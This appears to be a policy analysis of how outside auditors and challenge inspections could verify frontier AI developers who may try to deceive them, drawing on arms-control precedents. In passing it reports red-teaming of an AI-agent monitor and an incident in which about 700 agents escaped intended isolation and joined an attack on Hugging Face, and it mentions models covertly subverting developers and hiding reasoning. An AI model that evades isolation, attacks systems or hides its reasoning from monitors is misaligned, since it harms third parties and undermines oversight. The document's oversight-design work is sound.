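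A fixed end date gives the developer a reason to delay. If evaluators have 15 working days, a developer that takes five to produce a dataset has used up a third of the audit without refusing anything. With a flexible end date, the developer gains nothing by being slow. Continuous assessment also prevents it from waiting until the evaluators have left.

Documents are the easiest evidence for a deceptive developer to prepare. Coaching staff is harder, especially if the evaluators can choose whom to interview, and faking a working system is harder still. But evaluators need time to learn how the system works, so in a short audit they will tend to rely on documents even if the contract also lets them interview staff and examine the system.

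A deceptive developer would benefit most from a clause that let it withdraw before publication. It could let the audit run and cancel only if the evaluators found something. Charnock and colleagues mention such exit clauses as one way to reassure developers who fear legal trouble or bad publicity.

Going to the board works when someone lower in the company is deceiving the board, as Soviet officials deceived Gorbachev. If the directors approved the deception, the auditor needs to be able to report it to someone outside the company.

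Honest developers also often ask for short, narrow and confidential audits, because these cost less and protect trade secrets. Asking for such weak terms is therefore poor evidence of deception, but the terms still limit what a favourable result can prove.

### The first two assessments

In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee attacked part of the company's monitoring of its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's view that one of the weaknesses it found was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that working inside the company helped. But METR's account doesn't mention any assessment of what Anthropic's staff did once a monitor raised an alarm.

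That summer METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 AI agents were communicating with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR described the terms and limits of its work in unusual detail.

The parties agreed on the terms on 29 July, the day the three investigators arrived for a planned two-day stay. OpenAI set the period the investigators would study, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed publicly. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

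All seven questions were about the models and the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. It also excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had little time, which was a practical reason for a narrow scope. But an adversarial developer would also want an audit to cover only its models' behaviour and not the company's conduct.

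At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. In total they reviewed about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

They then tested whether this larger set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from their separate copy of the agents' message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had pieces missing, the set captured a bit over 90% of what the agents had done there.

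Comparing 100 messages with the transcripts behind them was a good check, similar to comparing North Korea's plutonium with its waste. A developer that wanted to remove an agent from the record would have had to remove it from the transcripts, the message board and other agents' replies. However, both records came from OpenAI, and 100 messages is a small sample. If somebody had withheld the transcripts behind 1% of the messages, the sample would have had a 37% chance of including none of those messages.

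The investigators could request data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. But they spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. This used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

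The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR found no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. An auditor who suspected the developer of deception would need to repeat at least some of the analysis with another developer's model. A model with public weights could run on the developer's premises, so no transcripts would have to leave.

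### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled only general support.

Evaluators responded by setting out the access they would need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and these risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Apollo therefore asks for access equivalent to an employee's.

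A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. It proposed that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one, then report publicly. This would at least stop a developer from changing its claims after the audit. But a list of claims can be incomplete, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

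Apollo's principles are for detecting models that covertly work against their developers. Treating the developer as an ally is reasonable in that search, but many of the resulting terms make less sense if the developer is the suspect.

### From a veto to redactions at Anthropic

METR published three reviews of Anthropic in the autumn, and the terms varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

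A veto over publication makes even the published reviews less reliable as evidence. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and vetoes the four that turn out badly. The public sees six reviews, all favourable and all honestly written. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used its veto this way. A simple protection is to announce each review before it starts, so that people notice if it is never published.

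In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR would get employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR's largest assessment at Anthropic had started in August, before Anthropic pledged this access, so it may not reflect everything the new arrangement allows. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small team that spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team reviewed internal data on performance, computing and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

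The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

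METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. METR had read a private version of the risk report, so it was judging the company on more than the public text.

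The disagreement is good evidence that the contract left METR free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Labelled redactions are also much better than a veto. But a reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR's judgement of it, and also has to trust that Anthropic showed METR what mattered, because the labels don't reveal anything METR never saw.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the description of what each will do. Two of the evaluators also published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

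| Organisation | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The internals of models during training | Its own analysis platform, run by researchers it places at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some lessons published along the way |
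| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | Not stated in OpenAI's outline |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests | One report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

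METR examines an OpenAI reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and may set its own priorities within that run. Choosing the largest run by a simple rule is better than letting the developer pick a flattering one, but METR would still need some form of compute accounting to confirm that no larger run exists. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover its monitors.

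Transluce's agreement with OpenAI contains one of the best protections for an auditor. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The same agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, though it will have access to at least one. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so under these terms Transluce could not have published its findings about it. Transluce would have had to report them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. This is useful if the committee is independent in practice, which outsiders can't easily judge.

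### What Apollo may publish

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and limit readers' ability to assess them.

The rule against removing unfavourable findings is hard to enforce, because the evidence for such a finding may also be a genuine trade secret. For example, OpenAI might remove, as a trade secret, training examples that reward a model for hiding its reasoning. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and say that OpenAI had removed the evidence, which would embarrass OpenAI but be less convincing than the examples.

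Apollo accepted a stricter rule on what OpenAI employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There are fair reasons for this rule. Employees make offhand remarks, and someone who works on one part of a system may be wrong about another. A formal statement also puts the company on record, so it can't later blame a confused engineer if the statement turns out to be false. But the rule also gives a company under suspicion a say over the evidence its employees provide. A dishonest company would attest to whatever helped it and refuse to attest to the rest, citing accuracy or confidentiality.

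Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who approaches it and isn't on a pre-approved list. This is a serious obstacle for an employee who knows of an undeclared training run, because going to Apollo would reveal their name to OpenAI only weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. Someone on the list can speak more freely, and a tip would still be useful even if Apollo couldn't publish it.

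An auditor could reduce the problem by routinely interviewing many employees chosen at random, so that an employee with something to report wouldn't stand out. The company would have to agree not to sit in on the interviews or see who said what.

### The dispute over scope

Critics immediately said that the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who called the scopes "very narrow" and said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

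OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

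The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz makes the same point but is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

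The lack of Slack access matters because staff write those messages for each other, usually before anyone knows that an auditor will read them. UN inspectors made progress in investigating Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX partly by searching for documents of this kind. An auditor could submit search terms rather than browse every conversation, have the company remove personal and unrelated material from the results, and check a random sample of the removed material. A developer could still move sensitive discussions elsewhere, but it would have to do so before it knew which searches the auditor would run.

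### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

In every assessment described here, the developer decided which evaluators to let in. A developer can therefore choose evaluators it expects to be lenient, or decline to invite a critical one back. Few organisations are qualified to do this work. One of them, METR, has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would lose access to much of what it exists to study if either company shut it out.

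METR acknowledges this pressure, even though it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy. It writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware it risked discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

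The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the free credits and for the speed at which they could use its models. At their request, OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. If it had kept the original limit, analysis that took one day at the final speed would have taken ten. An uncooperative developer could therefore delay an audit by keeping the limit low, while complying with every written term. The contract should specify computing resources as well as access.

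Transluce takes no money from OpenAI either, though OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the individuals Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Arms control offers a precedent for giving the inspected party this power. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to the individual inspectors the IAEA assigns to them. The important difference is that a state can't replace the IAEA with another agency.

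Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its work to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat its findings as those of an independent audit.

The prospect of a future job can also compromise an auditor. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before evaluators may join one of the developer's competitors, mainly to protect trade secrets. A similar ban should cover jobs at the audited company, to protect the auditor's independence. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols also have a section on conflicts and cooling-off periods.

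A regulator could remove most of the problem by choosing the auditor from an approved list and billing the developer, because the auditor would then have no reason to please the developer to be hired again. No AI law yet works this way for routine audits.

### What the law can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Companies can sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their riskiest models. The code exempts models that are about as safe as one already assessed, and developers that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator, so an adversarial developer could set unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied.

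The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office powers to examine a model without the developer's invitation. It can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

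The EU AI Act comes closer than any other AI law to letting an inspector choose the target. However, it mentions source code but not weights or activations, so a developer might contest a demand for white-box access. The fine for giving the AI Office misleading information also works only if the Office finds out.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. It requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit and to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer hires the auditor, who checks compliance with the section of the law that requires the framework. Because that section centres on a framework the developer wrote, a company that makes modest promises in it could pass easily.

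California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act focuses on safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Neither law requires companies to admit outside auditors, but both result in written statements that an auditor could later compare with the company's records.

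| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | Outside tests of its riskiest models, with exceptions, if it has signed |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, which can also do the work itself | Documents and access to the model, on pain of a fine |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An annual audit of compliance with the section on its published framework |
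| California SB 53 | No auditor required | Regular summaries of its own risk assessments |
| White House accord | The developer | Whatever it agrees to, since the accord is voluntary |

Courts can also compel disclosure. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A court could similarly demand an AI auditor's notes. That might deter some misconduct, but it also gives developers a reason to refuse voluntary audits or to insist that evaluators take away as few records as possible.

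The September accord between the White House and AI companies had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

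The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Its auditor would start work before the company had finished writing the standards for its controls, and the board committee might well meet before the auditor had produced a report.

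## Challenge inspections at short notice

A developer that signs an audit contract knows when the auditors will arrive and roughly what they will examine. A challenge inspection removes both advantages because it comes at short notice, follows a specific suspicion and goes to a place the host did not choose. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for challenge inspections, as well as managed access rules that let a host protect its secrets, but no country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

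### The procedure hour by hour

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the article. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. It must name the country, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. The requesting state must also supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, but it doesn't have to prove the violation.

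The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can let the inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it. The rules therefore give no veto to the accused or to a powerful ally.

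Preparations continue in the meantime. The deadlines below apply to a site the host never declared and are counted from when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry.

| Deadline | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host has learned the location |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host has started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
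| 36 hours | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 hours | The host has let the inspectors inside |
| 192 hours | The inspection, which may last 84 hours, has ended unless the host agreed to extend it |

Most of the possible delay comes from arguing about the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The host can propose a larger perimeter, but it must contain the whole area the accuser asked for. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that a host might want a larger perimeter to keep the waiting inspectors further from the suspect building and to have more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter stands.

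While they wait, the inspectors can take samples of air and soil in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They can photograph the traffic leaving the site and inspect vehicles, within the limits of managed access. They may not search people or private cars on the way out.

Altogether, the host may have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. For the first 24 hours nobody has to record what leaves the site, and for the next 24 the host may keep the only record. That is long enough to remove documents and small equipment, though probably not a production line.

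The inspectors must assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received. The council reviews the report and considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs.

### Why no country has asked for one

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. There seems to have been no request since the update either, although governments have had many suspicions.

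Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of the stockpile it declared. But Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three Syrian sites with missiles. Greengarden argues that if the three countries knew enough to target these sites, they could have requested inspections of them.

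One target, the Barzah research centre, had passed two OPCW inspections under a separate arrangement. But Syria had postponed the first, citing security, and ended up with more than five weeks' notice. Greengarden points out that this was enough time to move any chlorine cylinders.

Assad fell in December 2024. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026) reports that inspectors sent in May 2026 found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in a notorious 2013 attack. By then the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, other members had tried for a decade to bring Syria into compliance and failed. Their suspicions were correct, but none of them used a challenge inspection, the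 treaty's strongest tool, to test them. Such an inspection might not have found the rockets, since the accuser would have had to know which site to name and Assad might have refused entry.

The United States has accused Iran of violations since before 2002 and formally declared it non-compliant in 2018. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) describes Israel's bombing of a suspected Iranian chemical weapons site in June 2025. The United States could have requested an inspection, but Israel could not, because it has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

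Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through a fictional case. An accused country may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military sites, and Cuba had already accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay. The accuser also has to protect its intelligence sources, which is difficult because the OPCW passes the request on to the accused, including the information behind the suspicion.

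An inspection might also find nothing. Tucker thinks inspectors would be unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. An accuser might therefore provoke a diplomatic crisis and get an ambiguous report. Greengarden quotes a related concern about sending investigators to Syria, that a team that found nothing would help Russia discredit the OPCW. Russia couldn't have blocked an inspection alone, but it could have created political problems for whoever requested one.

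The first request for a challenge inspection also becomes harder to make the longer states wait. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that expectations and likely media attention grow every year, while the deterrent effect weakens. States have used milder or improvised methods instead. They created special missions for Syria, and in March 2026 France took part in a joint request for clarification, mentioned in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Under that procedure, the accused country has ten days to reply. Russia, China and Iran have argued that states must exhaust such consultations before they request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, partly because the negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible" in the clause about consulting first.

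The practical arrangements have also deteriorated. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the OPCW which points of entry its inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. In Tucker's fictional case, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew there each had room for only ten of them per flight.

### Who does the inspecting

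The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, held a two-day event in April 2026 at which researchers looked for lessons for AI. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analysed 99 verification mechanisms and found that treaty organisations or outside bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. When only two countries made an agreement, they inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases.

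This is modest support for giving challenge inspections to a standing institution, because thirteen is a small number and the database seems to record what agreements provide for rather than what inspectors did. An institution can also be well suited to carrying out an inspection but unable to start one. The head of the OPCW (2025) told member states that its staff cannot initiate any investigation themselves.

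### Requesting an inspection of an AI developer

Challenge inspections for AI should let the inspecting body call an inspection on its own suspicion. The auditor already under contract should have this right because it knows the developer's systems. A regulator should have it too, because an auditor that needs the developer's goodwill will hesitate to accuse it. Employees, customers and competitors could submit evidence to either. Competitors should not be able to call an inspection directly, because they would profit from disrupting a rival.

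The evidence for a challenge inspection needs to support a specific claim that the inspection could confirm or refute. For example, an engineer might tell the auditor that colleagues fine-tuned the audited model over the weekend to make it behave well in tests. Unexplained power use, or a mismatch between the public service's answers and the audited model's, would also qualify. A general suspicion that the company is hiding something shouldn't be enough.

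It makes sense to require less evidence for preserving records than for searching them. Preserving them uses some of the developer's storage, whereas a search exposes its secrets and takes up its staff's time.

The developer should learn what the auditor suspects and which systems it wants to examine, but not who provided the information. In a small team, the accusation alone may reveal the source. An auditor that already makes random visits can avoid this by making the next visit sooner and including the suspect system among several others.

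A panel with no financial ties to the developer could be allowed to block a request. As in the treaty, the inspection should go ahead unless a large majority of the panel objects within hours, and neither the auditor nor the developer should have a vote. But under the treaty, the host learns the location before anyone watches the exits. An AI developer must be unable to destroy anything by the time it learns of the request, so preservation has to start before then, and the panel can meet afterwards.

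Some proposals for AI have shortened the treaty's deadlines. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty, cuts the time for answering a request for clarification from ten days to five, and says even that may be too long. Five days is reasonable for a written explanation, but a model's weights may need to be secured in less than five minutes.

### A record that exists before the request

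Exit monitoring works because trucks have to leave through a gate, but files don't have to. Even a 744-gigabyte model fits on a portable drive that someone could carry out in a pocket, which the treaty's inspectors are not allowed to search. AI auditors therefore need a record of the weights, logs and computing jobs made before anyone became suspicious.

The record can be a hash chain. Each time something happens, the system adds an entry and computes a hash from that entry and the previous hash:

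hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The developer could recompute the whole chain to hide this, so it has to send the latest hash to the auditor at regular intervals. If it does so every five minutes, it can rewrite at most the last five minutes of entries without contradicting a hash the auditor holds. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so a year of these hashes comes to about 3.4 megabytes.

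The entries should include:

- the hash of every checkpoint and of every set of weights that serves customers;
- every computing job, with the chips, code and data it used;
- every change to system prompts, filters and the rules that decide which model answers;
- every deletion, and every time someone switches off part of the record.

In the example of the engineer's report, fine-tuning the model on 128 chips would have taken about 33 hours. The auditor would look for a job of that size over the weekend and for weights that first appeared on Monday. If the record contained neither, the auditor could check whether any group of 128 chips had drawn power for 33 hours without a matching job in the record.

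A hash chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since the deposit, but the entry may have been false from the start. The developer could have recorded the fine-tuning as ordinary customer traffic, or run it on machines outside the system. The auditor should periodically compare the record with power readings and the chips' own counters, even when nothing looks suspicious. Ideally, equipment that the developer can't alter would write some of the entries.

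A hash also can't restore a deleted file, so the developer needs a standing duty to keep the files themselves for an agreed period, say six months. Two hundred checkpoints of 744 gigabytes each would need about 149 terabytes, which is not much for a company that runs data centres. If the developer can't produce a file whose hash is registered, the auditor has good reason to ask what happened to it.

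Once a request arrives, the duty to preserve evidence should become stricter. The developer would have to stop deleting or overwriting any weights, training data, training environments, logs and staff messages that the request covers, including messages set to delete automatically. Customers could keep using the model, because preserving a copy doesn't require shutting it down. Courts already impose a similar duty on companies that expect a lawsuit.

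The auditor can then examine the preserved material in stages, starting with the record and the hash of the weights in use. If those leave doubts, it can inspect training data, run interpretability tools on the preserved weights and interview staff. The treaty's inspectors have to finish in 84 hours, but an AI auditor could spend weeks on the analysis because the preserved copy won't change. It should still interview staff early, before they have time to agree on a story.

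### Inspections that don't need an accuser

An automatic trigger would avoid the political consequences of an accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that unexplained computing activity should trigger an inspection under an international AI treaty. They argue that verification can't depend on states being willing to accuse each other, because states have not requested challenge inspections of violators with a powerful protector.

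Choosing the threshold for triggering an inspection is difficult. Suppose an auditor checks ten data centres every day, comparing the power each one uses with what its declared work should need. Honest errors vary by 2% (one standard deviation) and follow a normal distribution. A threshold of 6% would then produce about five false alarms a year, and raising it to 8% would reduce this to about one every nine years. But a developer that knew the threshold could stay just below it and hide the use of nearly 8% of its chips. If it had 100,000 chips, that would be about 8,000, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

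Like compute accounting, such a trigger would miss a fine-tuning run. Triggers based on the record would be more useful there, because a gap in the log, a deleted checkpoint or a set of weights with no training job behind it could each start an inspection, however few chips were involved.

An auditor already under contract could also make unannounced visits on random dates. If it makes 12 visits a year, the chance that at least one falls during a period of hidden activity is

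1 − (1 − days of activity / 365)¹².

This gives about 97% for a 90-day training run, but only 6% for two-day fine-tuning. A reliable record improves the odds a lot, because the auditor can review everything since its last visit.

Regular visits also reduce the drama that Bertha describes. If auditors come every month, another visit is not an accusation, and nobody is embarrassed when the auditors find nothing wrong.

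### Permanent presence

The most thorough option is to station inspectors at the site permanently. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, they watched every truck leaving the factory to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

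This was much easier than auditing an AI company. The inspectors could check at the factory gate for one kind of object, too big to hide in a car, and did not have to understand everything that happened inside. Auditors have no comparable point at which to check a model.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose a "whole-lab inspection" to verify an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access, could question employees, and could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and computing records. This is far more access than any company has granted or pledged to an outside auditor.

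Choussat and Khoja say that the idea needs no new technology, because companies already keep most of these records and AI agents could help read them. They think inspectors could easily find prohibited training runs. That is plausible for large runs, which involve many people and leave records in many places, but less convincing for small ones, because the company would write the logs the inspectors read. Read-only access keeps inspectors from damaging anything, but the company could still edit the records before they look. METR's experience at OpenAI also suggests that AI agents can miss the most important findings in a large collection of documents.

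Inspectors who sit next to the staff for months, as Choussat and Khoja propose, have a clear advantage over those who only visit. They learn what normal work looks like, can respond within minutes when something changes, and are easier for a worried employee to find. For sites without inspectors, Choussat and Khoja would rely on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which work best for large projects.

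Inspectors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they inspect. Rotating them helps, but the inspectorate loses expertise when they leave. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years, and has had to rehire former ones to recover some of the skills it lost.

| Arrangement | What starts it | Works best against | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | A specific suspicion | Something an employee or outsider has noticed | Violations nobody suspects or dares to report |
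| Automatic trigger | A reading or record outside agreed limits | Large undeclared training runs; gaps in the record | Small runs with false but consistent records |
| Unannounced visit | A random date | Concealment that lasts for weeks | Short violations that left no record |
| Permanent presence | Nothing, since the inspectors are already there | Sudden changes and informal cover-ups | Work at sites without inspectors |

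A small permanent team with a reliable record could do most of the routine work. It would still need the right to make challenge inspections, because a developer that knows where the inspectors are stationed can hide work elsewhere.

### Espionage, harassment and cost

Developers will object that inspectors could steal their secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal much of this information through hacking and bribed employees, so inspection would change little. This understates the added risk, because stealing secrets takes effort and may fail, whereas an inspector would get them legally and with help from the company's staff. The argument would also do little to reassure a developer mainly worried about a commercial rival.

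The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused country from the inspection team. An AI inspectorate could likewise exclude people with ties to the developer's competitors. British officials ran trial inspections at their own government's sites and concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access if the host prepared carefully. Much of an AI inspection could also take place inside a secure enclave.

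Another objection is that hostile governments or rivals would harass a developer with repeated inspections. The treaty's record gives little support to this fear, since no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. But AI companies compete more directly than most countries do, and a rival could benefit from a week's disruption before a major release. Denying competitors the right to call inspections removes most of the temptation. Penalizing requests made in bad faith would also help, but penalizing every request that led to no findings would soon deter auditors from making them.

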